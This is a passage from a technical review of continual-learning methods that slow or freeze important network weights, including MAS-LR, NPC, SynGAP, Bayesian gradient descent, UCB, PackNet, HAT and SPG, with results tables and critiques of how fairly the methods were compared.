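| Dropout only | 0.744 | 0.931 | 0.786 |
| MAS-Fix | 0.755 | 0.954 | 0.781 |
| MAS-LR | 0.756 | 0.960 | 0.778 |
| MAS-LR with dropout | 0.761 | 0.965 | 0.778 |
| Training on all domains together | 0.783 | 0.997 | 0.776 |

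With MAS-LR, the average drop on earlier domains was 0.040, compared with 0.071 for the MAS penalty and 0.097 for fine-tuning. MAS-LR learned new domains about as well as the other methods. But the spread around each overall score is about 0.13, so MAS-LR's lead of 0.014 over the penalty is only suggestive, and MAS-LR and MAS-Fix are indistinguishable. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, did as well as the MAS penalty without estimating importance.

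MAS-LR has no strength setting like λ, which Özgün and colleagues count as an advantage. But without one, there is no simple way to increase or decrease protection. The balance between old and new domains depends on how the method caps and rescales importance.

MAS-LR sets a learning rate for each filter rather than each weight, by averaging importance over the filter. A filter is a group of weights that together detect one pattern in an image. Importance values within a filter were similar, and storing one for every weight would double the memory needed to save the model. The same averaging did not help the MAS penalty.

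Protecting weights in groups also has a theoretical justification. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Neuron-level Plasticity Control*, Paik, Oh and colleagues (2019) argue that two weights can each look unimportant even though changing both would do serious damage. Suppose a signal reaches an important neuron through two weights in a row, each equal to 0.01. The signal arrives at 0.0001 of its original strength. Raising either weight to 1 on its own lets through only 1% of the signal, but raising both lets through all of it. Lowering the learning rate of every weight that feeds into the important neuron prevents this, because the second weight then stays small.

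Their method, neuron-level plasticity control (NPC), gives each neuron a single learning rate that applies to all its incoming weights. They derive this rate from two costs. The cost of forgetting rises with the neuron's rate and with its importance C, while the cost of failing to learn falls as the rate rises. Minimizing the sum of the two gives approximately

η_neuron = α · √(√(β/C) − 1) if C < β, and 0 otherwise

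with an upper limit η_max. C is relative to the average importance in the neuron's layer. With the settings in their experiments (α and η_max both 0.1, β = 0.7), a neuron learns at the maximum rate when C is below 0.175 and at 64% of it when C is 0.35. Above 0.7 it stops learning, so even a neuron of average importance is frozen.

Paik and colleagues tested NPC on five tasks from MNIST and five from CIFAR-100, where it outperformed EWC, SI and MAS. They also measured how much neurons' responses changed after the network learned a second CIFAR-100 task. In one layer, the responses of the most important tenth of neurons changed by 0.094 on average, compared with 0.667 for the least important tenth.

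A version of NPC with a separate rate for each weight retained old tasks poorly, even though it protected about as many weights as standard NPC. AR1* also sets a rate for each weight, yet it performed as well as a penalty method. The two methods estimate importance differently, and AR1* handles its output layer separately, so either difference could explain the gap. Still, the NPC result shows that slowing many weights is not enough by itself to retain old tasks.

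### Adding rate scaling to replay

SynGAP does not use task boundaries. It keeps a running average of the Fisher information over the whole data stream and uses the latest values to scale each update. Its developers argue that penalties distort the loss and can produce gradients that grow with the number of tasks, whereas scaling by a factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink existing gradients.

On Split CIFAR-100, SynGAP reached a final accuracy of 27.28%. Replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier data into training, reached 17.60%, and EWC++, a version of EWC that keeps a single running average of the Fisher, reached 6.80%. On CORe50, the three methods reached 68.65%, 67.22% and 40.51%, in the same order.

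SynGAP uses a replay buffer, so these results show what rate scaling adds to replay. EWC++ appears to have had no buffer, since the SynGAP paper treats it purely as a regularization method. Comparing 27.28% with 6.80% therefore mixes the effects of the rule and the stored examples. Replay alone is a fairer baseline, and SynGAP's gain over it was 9.7 percentage points on Split CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on CORe50.

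The developers also changed one part of SynGAP at a time on Split CIFAR-100:

| Version | Accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full SynGAP | 27.28% | 37.87% | 6.91% |
| Importance that fades faster | 19.27% | 46.32% | 7.39% |
| Replay without rate scaling | 17.60% | 54.23% | 5.23% |
| Unbounded linear penalty instead of the tanh curve | 14.72% | 49.46% | 8.18% |

Both the bounded curve and the slow fading seem to matter. Rate scaling made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks (higher intransigence), but the difference is within the variation between runs. Every version kept the buffer, so it is unclear how well SynGAP's rule works without replay. The main results give the same accuracy for the replay baseline but a different forgetting figure from the 54.23% here, so the gain in accuracy is more certain than the exact reduction in forgetting.

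The comparison doesn't include a penalty method with the same buffer. Chaudhry and colleagues, who introduced EWC++, ran nearly this test in 2018 on ten class-incremental CIFAR-100 tasks. Without stored examples, EWC++ reached 23.1% and an unprotected network 10.2%. With 25 stored examples per class, they reached 33.6% and 12.9%, so adding the penalty to replay raised accuracy by about 21 points, twice SynGAP's gain. The networks and training differed, so this doesn't show that the penalty is better, but it suggests that 6.80% is a weak result for EWC++.

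The CORe50 results suggest the same conclusion. EWC++ had a forgetting score of 60.53%, compared with 41.56% for SGD with no protection. The penalty may have increased forgetting this much because it was poorly tuned, for example with a λ that made training unstable.

The benefit of adding protection to replay also depends on the number of stored examples. Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning*, added replay to AR1* on the 391-batch version of CORe50 and tested it with and without protection of important weights. Removing the protection lowered accuracy when there was no replay or only 500 stored images, but raised it slightly when there were enough stored images. With 3,000 images, the unprotected version came within 5 points of the accuracy from training on all the data together.

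Chaudhry and colleagues saw the same pattern with penalties. An unprotected network did as well as a penalised one once it had about 20 stored examples per class on MNIST, or 200 per class on CIFAR-100. This may partly explain why SynGAP gained much more over replay on CIFAR-100 than on CORe50. Rate scaling is most useful when there is little memory for old data. Storing 1,500 CORe50 images takes about 74 MB at one byte per colour value, several times the extra memory that AR1* needs.

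Slower learning can also reduce the computation needed for replay. Pellegrini and colleagues stored activations from a middle layer of the network instead of images, so that replayed examples could skip the layers below. Those layers must change slowly, or the stored activations will no longer match what the network would compute. The researchers therefore set the lower layers' learning rate to zero after the first batch. With 1,500 stored examples, replaying activations from one middle layer took about a third of the computation of replaying images and reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for images. Freezing the weights caused little of this loss, since accuracy was very close to that of ordinary replay when the researchers froze the same layers but replayed whole images.

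### Importance from a weight's own changes

All the methods so far estimate importance from gradients or activations. A simpler approach treats a weight as important if it changed a lot during earlier learning. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies this to unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained language model. Removal requests arrive one after another, and each counts as a task. Weights that earlier requests changed significantly get a low learning rate, and all others get a higher one. This is meant to keep later requests from removing the same features again, which would gradually damage the model's general abilities.

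Leon's rule is a continuous version of the idea. Each weight keeps a fading sum of its own recent changes:

Ω ← (1 − ν)Ω + |Δw|

The weight's learning rate is η/(1 + κΩ), where Ω is a decaying sum of the weight's recent changes. The rate falls to half of η when Ω reaches 1/κ. If the weight stops changing, Ω decays and the learning rate slowly rises back toward η. The rule doesn't need task boundaries, anchors or an estimate of how the weight affects the loss.

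This rule also slows a weight while it is still learning its first task. Suppose every step would normally move the weight by 0.001 in the same direction. After 500 steps, an unprotected weight has moved by 0.5, while a protected weight with κ = 10,000 and no fading has moved by only about 0.01. After 1,500 steps, the protected weight has moved by about 0.017, because the distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

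Leon tested the rule in a network modelled on octopus nerve cells, in which each artificial neuron is a small tree of branches. The network learned Split MNIST from rewards for correct answers instead of labels. During both training and testing, it received a code identifying the current task, which suppressed a different random half of the branches in each task. The comparison network learned from the same rewards by ordinary gradient training with Adam, without the rate-scaling rule.

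| Training | Steps per task | Accuracy just after each task | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam, no rate scaling | 1,500 | 99.4% | 19.8% | 99.5% |
| κ = 1,000 | 1,500 | 97.2% | 73.3% | 29.8% |
| κ = 10,000 | 1,500 | 96.6% | 86.8% | 12.3% |
| κ = 10,000 | 500 | 94.4% | 93.9% | 0.9% |
| κ = 10,000, no task code | 500 | 89.5% | 19.5% | 87.5% |

Raising κ tenfold cut forgetting by more than half and lowered accuracy on new tasks by only 0.6 points. Longer training increased forgetting, partly because protection fades. With ν = 0.0002, a weight's importance from the first task falls to 67% of its original value over four later tasks of 500 steps each, but to 30% over four tasks of 1,500 steps each. When Leon switched off the fading at κ = 1,000, forgetting fell from 29.8% to 23.0%.

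Without the task code, rate scaling did not work on MNIST, but it did better on a much easier problem, classifying iris flowers from four measurements. The network's accuracy on the first pair of species fell only from 100% to 98% after it learned a second pair, which shared one species with the first.

The large gap between Leon's method and Adam does not measure the effect of the rule alone, because the Adam network also used a slightly different gradient, learned its neurons' thresholds and had an extra penalty on activity. Leon points out that Adam may undo the protection from the task code, because it turns the small gradients in suppressed branches into steps of normal size.

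The only test in which Leon removed just the rate-scaling rule used an older version of the network, which learned differently. Final accuracy fell from 93.4% to 32.6%, so the rule clearly prevented forgetting. But when Leon fixed all the neurons at their initial weights and trained only the final readout, accuracy was 93.1%, so the rule in that version did little more than stop the neurons from changing. The newer version reached 93.9% with 500 steps per task, slightly better than the fixed network. With 1,500 steps, it learned each task better than the fixed network did but forgot enough to finish at 86.8%.

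## The case for using each weight's uncertainty as its learning rate

The designer of a rate-scaling method normally has to choose how to measure a weight's importance and how to convert it into a learning rate. Supporters of a Bayesian approach argue that both can follow from the single principle that a learner should change least what it is surest of. If training tracks how uncertain each weight is, Bayes' rule determines how far new data should move it, so no separate importance score is needed. New data move an uncertain weight much further than one that earlier data have already determined precisely.

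### Learning a single number

Suppose a learner estimates one number from noisy observations. Its current belief is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, and the noise has variance s². Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, give the exact Bayesian update for a new observation y. Rearranged, it is

1/v_new = 1/v + 1/s²

m_new = m + k(y − m), with k = v_new/s²

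The factor k, called the gain, is the fraction of the distance to the new observation that the estimate moves. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, three observations give:

| Observation | Gain | Estimate afterwards | Variance afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none yet | | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 1/4 |

By the hundredth observation the gain is 1/101. Nobody chose this schedule. It follows from adding up the evidence.

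The update is also a gradient step, with the new variance, v_new, as the learning rate. The loss for one observation is (y − m)²/(2s²), and its gradient with respect to m is −(y − m)/s², so the new estimate is m − v_new × gradient.

This calculation is the simplest case of the Kalman filter, which estimates many linked quantities at once. *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (2017) applies the filter to network weights, and points out that the filter must keep tracking the variance even as the variance approaches zero, because it sets the correct learning rate. *Continual Learning in Deep Neural Network by Using a Kalman Optimiser* (2019) uses a Kalman filter more selectively, to limit how much a set of "long-term memory" weights, chosen at the end of each task, can change.

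Kessler and colleagues also gave the one-number learner two tasks, with about 110 observations centred on −1 followed by 110 centred on 1. The estimate ended near 0, the average of all the data, because the order of the observations does not affect the result. Joint training would reach the same compromise. This result requires the gain to keep falling during the second task, since a fixed gain would have kept the estimate moving towards 1.

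### A mean and a standard deviation for every weight

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value. To process a batch, the network draws a value for each weight:

w = μ + σε

where ε is random noise from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Training adjusts μ and σ to minimize the average loss over such draws, plus a term that measures how far the weights' distribution has moved from the prior. This second term stops σ from shrinking without good reason.

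The one-weight example shows which weights become certain. If the loss is ½c(w − u)², the noise in w raises the average loss by ½cσ², so noise is costly where the loss is steep. Starting from a standard deviation of σ₀, the best balance between the two terms is

1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + c

With σ₀ = 1, a weight with steepness c = 9 ends with a variance of 0.1, and a weight with c = 0.25 ends with 0.8. The Fisher information in EWC approximates the same steepness c. Over several tasks the steepnesses add up to a total Ω, and the variance becomes σ₀²/(1 + σ₀²Ω). Used as a learning rate, the variance has the same shape as Leon's curve 1/(1 + κΩ), with κ = σ₀². In this simple case, Bayesian inference leads to a familiar rate-scaling rule, but derives both the curve and the measure of importance.

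The initial value σ₀ remains a free choice, and it matters because it controls the overall rate as well as the strength of protection.

### Bayesian gradient descent

Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, turned this reasoning into a training method called Bayesian gradient descent (BGD). It treats every batch as new evidence, and the distribution after one batch serves as the prior for the next. The part of the objective that depends on a weight's new mean μ is

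(μ − μ_old)² / (2σ_old²) + average loss

At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

μ = μ_old − σ_old² × average gradient

The update multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's variance. The derivation starts from a quadratic penalty like EWC's, but this penalty pulls each weight toward its value one batch earlier, so the method doesn't need to store a copy of the weights from the end of a task.

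The gradient on the right depends on the new μ, which is still unknown. BGD therefore takes one step using the old values:

μ ← μ − ησ²G₁

σ ← σ√(1 + (½σG₂)²) − ½σ²G₂

G₁ is the gradient averaged over several random draws of the weights, G₂ is the average of the gradient times ε, and η is an extra tuning factor. This shortcut makes early steps too large. In the one-number example with η = 1, the first step would go from 0 to the observation at 2, while the exact update stops at 1. The error becomes small once σ² is small.

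G₂ measures how sharply the loss curves. If μ is at the bottom of a valley, draws to the right (positive ε) have a positive gradient and draws to the left (negative ε) have a negative one. The product of ε and the gradient is positive in both cases, so σ shrinks. Where the loss is flat, G₂ is zero and σ stays the same. Near a peak, G₂ is negative, so σ grows and the weight learns faster again.

Zeno and colleagues expected the uncertainty, σ, to shrink for only some weights during each task, and their measurements on Permuted MNIST matched this. Every σ started at 0.06. After the first task, many were still close to that value and a small fraction were far below it. That fraction grew with each new task. A weight whose σ falls from 0.06 to 0.006 learns at a hundredth of its original rate.

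In practice, BGD is only loosely Bayesian. Zeno and colleagues made up to 300 passes through each Permuted MNIST task, and BGD treats the same examples as new evidence on every pass, so σ shrinks more than Bayes' rule justifies. The method also needs tuning. On Split MNIST, Zeno and colleagues started σ at 0.017 in the class-incremental setting and 0.05 in the domain-incremental one, a roughly ninefold difference in the initial learning rate, which is proportional to σ².

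### Learning without task boundaries

BGD updates σ on every batch, so it can run without task boundaries. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates*, using ten Permuted MNIST tasks with no signal when the task changed. They renamed the method FOO-VB (fixed-point operator for online variational Bayes). Its diagonal version is essentially BGD with η = 1. A second version also tracks how the uncertainties of different weights depend on each other. For a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, storing all of these dependences would take about 95 GB, so this version approximates them with two small matrices that take 1.2 MB.

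The table gives average accuracy after ten tasks, with the best settings for each method.

| Method | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Adam | 52.6% |
| SGD | 76.9% |
| Adagrad | 82.4% |
| MAS | 84.6% |
| Online EWC | 85.1% |
| FOO-VB, diagonal | about 88% |

The matrix version did better, losing only about 2% in average accuracy over the ten tasks. The researchers had to adapt MAS and online EWC to update importance at every step, which may have weakened them. Adagrad's result is more revealing, because this ordinary optimizer closed about half the gap between SGD and diagonal FOO-VB without any Bayesian inference. Adagrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, so a weight's rate can only fall.

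In a second test, the tasks blended gradually into one another, with no boundaries. Diagonal FOO-VB reached about 94% and SGD 78%.

BGD's 2018 results were mixed compared with methods that receive task boundaries. In one experiment, it learned five image datasets in sequence, each with its own output layer: MNIST, notMNIST (letters), Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. BGD's average accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 69.6% for SGD, 77.2% for SI and 83.0% for a penalty closely related to EWC. BGD protected old tasks less than that penalty did but learned new ones better, with 86.4% against 97.8% on the first dataset and 66.0% against 53.3% on the last.

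On domain-incremental Permuted MNIST with short training, BGD scored 84.4%, about the same as SGD (84.6%) and far below SI (93.9%). With 300 passes over each task, BGD performed about as well as SI. BGD may need long training before σ separates important weights from unimportant ones.

### Uncertainty-guided continual learning

Ebrahimi, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the same idea in a simpler way. Their method, UCB, trains a Bayesian network by ordinary gradient descent on μ and on a second number ρ. The standard deviation is σ = log(1 + e^ρ), which is always positive. The steps are:

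1. Train on the first task with the same learning rate for every weight, until the loss stops improving.
2. Multiply the learning rate of each μ by that weight's σ.
3. Leave the learning rate of ρ unchanged.
4. Train on the next task with these rates, then repeat from step 2.

UCB multiplies the learning rate by σ, although the derivation gives the variance σ². A weight whose σ is a tenth of another's learns at a tenth of the other's rate under UCB and a hundredth under BGD. UCB's rates also stay constant within a task, except that they all fall when progress stalls, so the method uses task boundaries during training. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that it doesn't strictly need them, because σ is available at any time.

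UCB's loss uses the same broad prior, centred on zero, for every task instead of carrying forward the distribution learned on the old task, so only the learning rates protect old weights. A weight that matters only to task 1 could therefore become uncertain again during task 2. However, after each task the published algorithm multiplies the current rate by σ, not the original rate, so reductions compound. If σ is 0.1 after each of three tasks, the rate falls to a thousandth of its starting value.

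The researchers chose to scale only μ's learning rate based on an experiment on MNIST split into two tasks. They varied which rates to scale, and compared 1/σ with |μ|/σ (the signal-to-noise ratio) as the measure of importance. The table gives final accuracy, with backward transfer in brackets.

| Rates scaled | Importance 1/σ | Signal-to-noise ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| μ only | 99.2% (0.00) | 98.4% (−0.03) |
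| ρ only | 98.7% (−0.04) | 98.7% (−0.52) |
| Both | 98.0% (−0.02) | 98.8% (−0.32) |

Scaling only μ's rate by σ gave the best accuracy and no forgetting. A plausible reason not to scale ρ's rate is that σ must be free to shrink when a later task starts to depend on the weight. But the differences between the variants are tiny. In another test on the same benchmark, increasing the number of random draws per step from 10 to 15 lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98.3%, almost as large a change as any in the table.

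A variant called UCB-P freezes important weights instead of lowering their learning rates. After each task, it ranks the weights in every layer by signal-to-noise ratio. A weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 has a ratio of 5 and probably matters, whereas one with μ = 0.01 and the same σ could as easily be zero. UCB-P freezes the weights with the highest ratios, resets the rest to zero and makes them available to later tasks. It also saves a mask of the weights each task uses, so it needs to know the task at test time to apply the right mask.

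### Results on harder image tasks

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran two larger tests, both task-incremental. The first divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and CIFAR-100 into five tasks of 20 classes, and alternated between the two datasets at random. The second used eight datasets in turn, including faces, traffic signs, digits and clothing. They compared UCB with methods including EWC, hard attention to the task (HAT) and Bayesian fine-tuning. HAT learns a nearly binary mask over the network's units for each task. Bayesian fine-tuning trains the same kind of Bayesian network as UCB but doesn't adjust the learning rates.

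The "when learned" columns give average accuracy just after each task, calculated by subtracting the reported backward transfer from final accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10/100, when learned | CIFAR-10/100, final | Eight datasets, when learned | Eight datasets, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | 76.3% | 68.89% | 66.2% | 43.09% |
| EWC | 74.0% | 72.46% | 68.7% | 50.68% |
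| HAT | 78.4% | 78.32% | 81.7% | 81.59% |
| UCB-P | 79.2% | 77.32% | 82.9% | 80.38% |
| UCB | 80.2% | 79.44% | 84.9% | 84.04% |
| Bayesian network, all tasks together | | 83.93% | | 84.1% |

UCB had the highest final accuracy of the sequential methods in both tests, and on the eight datasets it almost matched training on all of them together. It beat HAT by 1.1 and 2.5 points. HAT forgot less, so UCB's lead comes entirely from learning each task better initially.

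The methods used different networks, which complicates this comparison. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe using ResNet-18 for UCB and AlexNet, an older design, for most of the other methods, with matched parameter counts. They chose AlexNet because the other methods did worse with ResNet-18. HAT, for example, fell from 78.3% to 56.8% on the CIFAR sequence. UCB scored 79.4% with AlexNet and 79.7% with ResNet-18, so its small lead on that sequence does not depend on the newer design.

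### How much of the gain comes from the rates

A Bayesian network might forget less than an ordinary one even without adjusted learning rates, because training with noisy weights favours solutions that tolerate small changes to them. Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of network on the five tasks of Split MNIST without protection against forgetting. The ordinary network reached 90.6% accuracy and the Bayesian one 93.4%, while UCB, which adjusts the rates, reached 99.6%. This suggests that the Bayesian network contributed about 3 points and the adjusted rates about 6. The 3-point gain is uncertain because the standard deviations for the two fine-tuned networks were 1.1 and 2.0 points. Split MNIST is also an easy test, since an ordinary network reached 98.5% with everything except its output layers frozen after the first task.

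The two harder tests have no ordinary fine-tuning result, so they only let us measure how much the learning rates contribute. UCB beat Bayesian fine-tuning by 10.6 points on the CIFAR sequence and 41.0 points on the eight datasets. Reduced forgetting accounts for 6.7 and 22.3 of those points, respectively, and higher accuracy on each task just after learning it accounts for the other 3.8 and 18.7.

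This second part is surprising because protecting old weights usually makes new tasks harder to learn. It accounts for almost the whole gain on Permuted MNIST, where Bayesian fine-tuning reached 90.0% and UCB 97.4%, since fine-tuning lost only 0.6 points to forgetting. The protected weights may hold features that help with later tasks, or the baseline's learning rate may have been too high. σ is normally below 1, so UCB lowers learning rates across the whole network as well as lowering some more than others. A baseline that lowered every rate by the same amount would separate these two effects, but none of the baselines does this.

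Some of UCB's other results are harder to trust. On Permuted MNIST with a small network, UCB reached 91.4%. The main text lists two rival Bayesian methods at 86.3% and 90.5%, but the appendix lists them at 93.3% and 94.6%, which would put both ahead of UCB.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also report that UCB works without the task's identity at test time, scoring 71.2% on the CIFAR sequence and 98.7% on Split MNIST. But Bayesian fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting, scored 98.1% on Split MNIST in the same test. A network that had forgotten its earlier digits would score 50% at most, so the test was probably easier than the usual class-incremental setting.

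### Whether better inference prevents forgetting

If forgetting comes from poor inference, a more accurate distribution over the weights should reduce it. FOO-VB's matrix version works better than its diagonal version, which fits this prediction. Kessler and colleagues tested it more directly with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. They trained a network with 10 hidden units on five simple tasks, each requiring it to separate two classes of points on a plane. After each task, they fitted a flexible distribution to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task.

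The network still forgot, even though it classified every test point correctly when it trained on all five tasks together, so suitable weights existed. Variational continual learning (VCL), which carries forward only a mean and a variance for each weight, did clearly better when it had a separate output layer for each task. With a single output layer, it did barely better than plain SGD on Split MNIST. Kessler and colleagues conclude that the separate output layers, rather than the inference, preserved the old tasks.

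The researchers acknowledge that the fitted distribution left out some weight settings that later tasks needed, so the inference was not exact from the second task onwards. The result therefore doesn't refute the Bayesian argument in principle. But it shows that a good approximation can fail even on a tiny network, which is a reason for caution about UCB's main results, which also relied on separate output layers.

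### The cost of keeping track of uncertainty

A Bayesian network stores two numbers per weight, μ and σ, which is one fewer than EWC stores. But with a fixed memory budget, it can have only half as many weights as an ordinary network. Ebrahimi and colleagues halved the number of weights in their Bayesian network to match the total number of parameters.

Random draws are the larger burden, since each one needs its own forward and backward pass. Both UCB and diagonal FOO-VB normally use 10 draws per batch. When Zeno and colleagues trained BGD on CIFAR-10, an epoch with 10 draws took 10.7 times as long as with SGD. Two draws took 2.4 times as long and gave about the same accuracy (89.3%, against 89.0% with 10). The matrix version of FOO-VB is far slower. One step with 10 draws took 0.68 seconds, compared with 0.0024 seconds for SGD, and the main experiments used 2,500 draws.

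A newer optimizer called IVON has largely removed the extra running time. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) sets out the algorithm, which keeps a running estimate h of each weight's curvature. In simplified form,

μ ← μ − α · gradient / (h + δ)

σ² = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

where α is the base learning rate, δ is a small constant and λ is the number of training examples. The step is therefore proportional to σ², as in BGD. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) reports that IVON needs only one draw per step. It trained the language model GPT-2 and the image classifier ResNet-50 in almost the same time as AdamW, with slightly better final accuracy.

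These were ordinary training runs, so they don't test forgetting. Like Adam's v̂, IVON's h is a running average that gradually discards old gradients. Unless the average decays very slowly, a weight that matters only for an old task will become uncertain again and start to change.

Random draws take even less computation when each weight can only be −1 or +1. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cottart, Ballet and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiMU, which stores one number λ per weight to set the probability that the weight is +1. Its learning rate depends on the direction of the step as well as on certainty. For a nearly certain weight, a gradient that reinforces the current sign gets the full rate α_max, while an opposing gradient of size g gets α_max/(1 + 4α_max·g), which is a fifth of the full rate when g and α_max are both 1. BiMU also pulls λ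 gently back towards its starting value, because over very long training a weight can become so certain that it stops learning. MESU, from *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025), addresses the same problem for ordinary weights.

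## The case for freezing weights and units outright

Supporters of freezing argue that slowing an important weight only delays the damage. In the one-weight example (η = 0.1, c₂ = 1), a weight whose learning rate is 1% of normal still moves 10% of the way to the second task's optimum in 100 steps, 63% in 1,000 and more than 99% in 5,000. If the rate is zero, the weight doesn't move, however long later training lasts.

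Freezing only the important weights is not enough because, as Paik and colleagues argue, an important neuron can still change through its other incoming weights. A method meant to prevent all forgetting must also block the effect of those weights. Most such methods use a mask, which records the weights or units each task uses and switches off everything else when the network runs that task.

### PackNet: prune, freeze and repeat

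Large trained networks contain many redundant weights. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, free these weights for later tasks by pruning, which means setting them to zero:

1. Train the network on a task.
2. In each layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of this task's weights to zero.
3. Retrain the surviving weights briefly to recover the lost accuracy.
4. Freeze the survivors permanently and record which task they belong to.
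5. Train the zeroed weights on the next task. The frozen weights still contribute to the output, so the new task can use old features.
6. Return to step 2, pruning only the new task's weights.

At test time, the user selects a task and the network zeroes every weight that later tasks added. The output for the first task is then exactly what it was after step 4. Keeping the output identical also requires freezing the biases and normalization statistics, which Mallya and Lazebnik do after the first task.

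The masks take little memory. Each task uses its own weights and those of all earlier tasks, so the network only has to store the number of the first task that used each weight. For four tasks, that is two bits per weight, or about 34 MB for a 537 MB network.

Each task leaves fewer free weights for the next. The table shows this for a network with 134 million weights that prunes half of them after the first task and 75% of each later task's weights.

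| After task | Weights this task keeps | Weights still free | Free share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67.0 million | 67.0 million | 50% |
| 2 | 16.8 million | 50.3 million | 38% |
| 3 | 12.6 million | 37.7 million | 28% |
| 4 | 9.4 million | 28.3 million | 21% |
| 10 | 1.7 million | 5.0 million | 4% |

Mallya and Lazebnik used this schedule on an ImageNet classifier, adding datasets of birds, cars and flowers. The first pruning raised the error on ImageNet from 28.4% to 29.3%, where it stayed. With Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains the network to reproduce its old outputs, the error ended at 39.2%. The pruned network did almost as well on the new tasks as separate networks would have. On cars, for example, its average error was 18.1%, compared with 14.0% for a separate network and 56.4% when only a new output layer was trained. But error was higher on tasks added later,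 because fewer weights were free. The error on cars was 16.0% when they were the first of the three datasets added, 18.3% when second and 19.9% when third.

### Protecting whole units

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, protect units (neurons or filters) instead of single weights. In their method, HAT, every unit has an attention value a for each task, which multiplies the unit's output. The network learns these values along with its weights:

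a = sigmoid(s · e)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, e is a trainable number, and s is a scale that rises during each epoch from almost zero to 400. At first every a is close to ½, so all units are equally active. By the end, e = 0.02 gives a = 0.9997 and e = −0.02 gives a = 0.0003, so almost every unit is either on or off.

After each task, HAT stores the highest attention that any task so far has given each unit. While the network learns the next task, HAT scales the gradient of the connection from unit j to unit i:

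gradient ← [1 − min(aᵢ, aⱼ)] × gradient

If both stored values are 1, the connection is frozen. If either is 0, it learns at the full rate. Connections from unused units into protected ones can therefore still change, but this cannot harm the old task because the mask silences the unused units whenever the network runs that task. Paik and colleagues' NPC has no such mask, so it has to slow or freeze every connection into an important neuron.

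HAT also adds a penalty to the loss for each previously unused unit that a new task uses, but doesn't penalize reusing old units. Capping s at a lower value leaves some attention values between 0 and 1, which makes HAT a form of rate scaling.

Tracking units requires storing far fewer values than tracking weights. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units have a million connections but only 2,000 attention values per task. Tracking units is also less precise. If earlier tasks use 300 units in each layer, HAT freezes all 90,000 connections between those units, including any that contribute nothing. If they use 900 units per layer, it freezes 81% of the connections.

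Pruning whole units can also free less space than pruning individual weights. When Mallya and Lazebnik pruned filters instead of weights, they could remove only about 30% of the filters without substantially harming ImageNet accuracy, and most of those were in the last few layers. With filter pruning, the error on the birds dataset was 35.7%, compared with 24.2% for weight pruning and 36.8% for training only a new output layer.

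Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in random order, with a separate output layer for each. They scored final accuracy on a scale where 0 matches joint training and −1 matches guessing. HAT scored −0.06, EWC −0.25 and plain SGD −0.66. Progressive neural networks, which give each task its own frozen column of weights, scored −0.11.

However, a mask only prevents forgetting if it covers everything that affects the old task. Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, found that HAT lost only 0.1 points to forgetting on 20 Permuted MNIST tasks, but 45.6 on Split CIFAR-100, where an unprotected network lost 54.0. The CIFAR test used ResNet-18, whose normalization layers could explain the loss if their statistics kept changing.

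### Between slowing and freezing

Some methods freeze only part of what they protect, or almost none of it. NPC, which freezes only the more important neurons, reached an average accuracy of 71.9% on the first five of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, while MAS reached 65.5% and EWC 64.6%. The version of NPC that set a learning rate for each weight averaged 50.7%, and its accuracy on the first task was 26.0%, compared with 69.2% for NPC. PackNet also protects individual weights, but its masks keep later changes from affecting earlier tasks.

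Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning*, argue that hard masks use up the network too quickly. Their method, SPG, gives each weight an importance γ and scales its gradient accordingly:

γ = |tanh((G − mean) / standard deviation)|

gradient ← (1 − γ) × gradient

G is the weight's gradient on the task's data after training, and the mean and standard deviation are over all weights in the layer. A weight whose gradient is one standard deviation from the mean keeps 24% of its normal learning rate, and one three standard deviations away keeps 0.5%. SPG stores the highest γ from any task so far. It also slows the new output layer by the average γ, because otherwise most of the learning would happen in that layer.

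Konishi and colleagues deleted weights to test whether the gradients left over after training measure importance. On the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, deleting the 10% of weights with the highest γ cut accuracy from 75.5% to 19.4%, while deleting a random 10% cut it to 69.5%.

They then compared SPG with other methods on nine sequences of tasks. In five sequences, each task had new classes. In the other four, the tasks were similar, such as recognizing smiles on different celebrities. One of the other methods was winning subnetworks (WSN), described in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks* (2023). WSN learns a score for every weight, uses the highest-scoring weights for each task and updates only those that no earlier task has used. "Learning" in the table is accuracy just after each task minus the accuracy of a separate network.

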